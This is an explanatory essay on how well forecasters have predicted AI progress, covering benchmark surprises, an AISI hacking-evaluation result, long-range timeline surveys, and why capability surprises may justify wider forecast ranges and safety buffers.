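Forecasts have become fairly good on tests that people know well. In a survey about progress during 2025, participants predicted scores on five tests related to AI research, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast mostly right. However, the participants were not typical of the public. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and people with such views may be less likely to underestimate progress.

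AI models have improved at hacking faster than people expected. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them. Epoch AI estimates that the model was ahead of the trend, which also points to a real acceleration, whatever its cause. But progress was uneven. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, which represents industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first.

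Long-range forecasts still differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2030 that general AI exists, and a 20.5 percent chance for 2050, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published new forecasts in June 2026. Assuming general AI arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster chose 2047 and the median expert 2050. For these forecasts, general AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

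*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found weak signs of the opposite error, that forecasters had expected more progress than actually happened, but not enough to be sure. It collected all 259 questions that Metaculus had listed under AI and used the combined prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, to avoid counting forecasts from when the answer was already obvious. Many of the questions had only a dozen or so predictions by that point.

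### Earlier dates or wider ranges

Some people conclude from these surprises that general AI will arrive earlier than forecasters think. Others conclude only that nobody knows when it will arrive, so forecasts should cover a wider range of dates. If forecasters were merely too confident, results should land above and below their forecasts about equally often. In June 2022, three of Steinhardt's four results came in above the forecast. That alone is weak evidence that forecasters guess too low, because four fair coin tosses give at least three heads about 31 percent of the time. The size of the errors on MATH and MMLU is better evidence, and so is the Hypermind forecasters' guessing too low on MMLU again the next year.

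Raising forecasts was the right response to surprising scores on language and mathematics tests, as Steinhardt's success in 2023 shows. The scores are a weaker reason to expect general AI sooner. Progress on MATH was years ahead of the 2021 forecasts. Metaculus users expected a weakly general system by 2025 or 2026, but in July 2026 none had yet met the question's conditions. The date of general AI depends on the slowest of many abilities, and on whether anyone builds a system that combines them. A surprise about one ability should bring the forecast date forward only if that ability was among those delaying general AI.

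A forecast also depends on whether a surprise is a single gain or a faster rate of progress. Suppose a score rises by 5 points a year and a new prompt adds 20 points. The score will reach any later target four years early, but it will still rise by 5 points a year. The rate increases only if people keep finding such techniques. Davidson and colleagues expect that people will, partly because researchers have often improved on earlier techniques and combined them, but they don't know how much all the techniques together can add.

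Widening a forecast's range can change what people should do, even if the midpoint stays the same. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2045 and a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2030. After a few surprises, she decides that she knows less than she thought. She keeps 2045 as the midpoint but raises the chance for 2030 to 15 percent, and she also allows more for very late dates. For a government or company preparing for early arrival, tripling the chance for 2030 may matter more than moving the midpoint by a few years.

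Abilities that nobody listed give little reason to change the forecast date. CLIP's ability to read text and GPT-3's ability to write programs showed that developers' lists were incomplete, so researchers have reason to test more widely and expect further surprises. Underrated models are easier to allow for, because researchers can measure how much prompts, tools and extra attempts have improved earlier results. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer for such improvements. If a model would be dangerous at a score of 50 percent on some test, and new techniques might plausibly add 15 points after its release, the developer should have safeguards ready when the model scores 35 percent.
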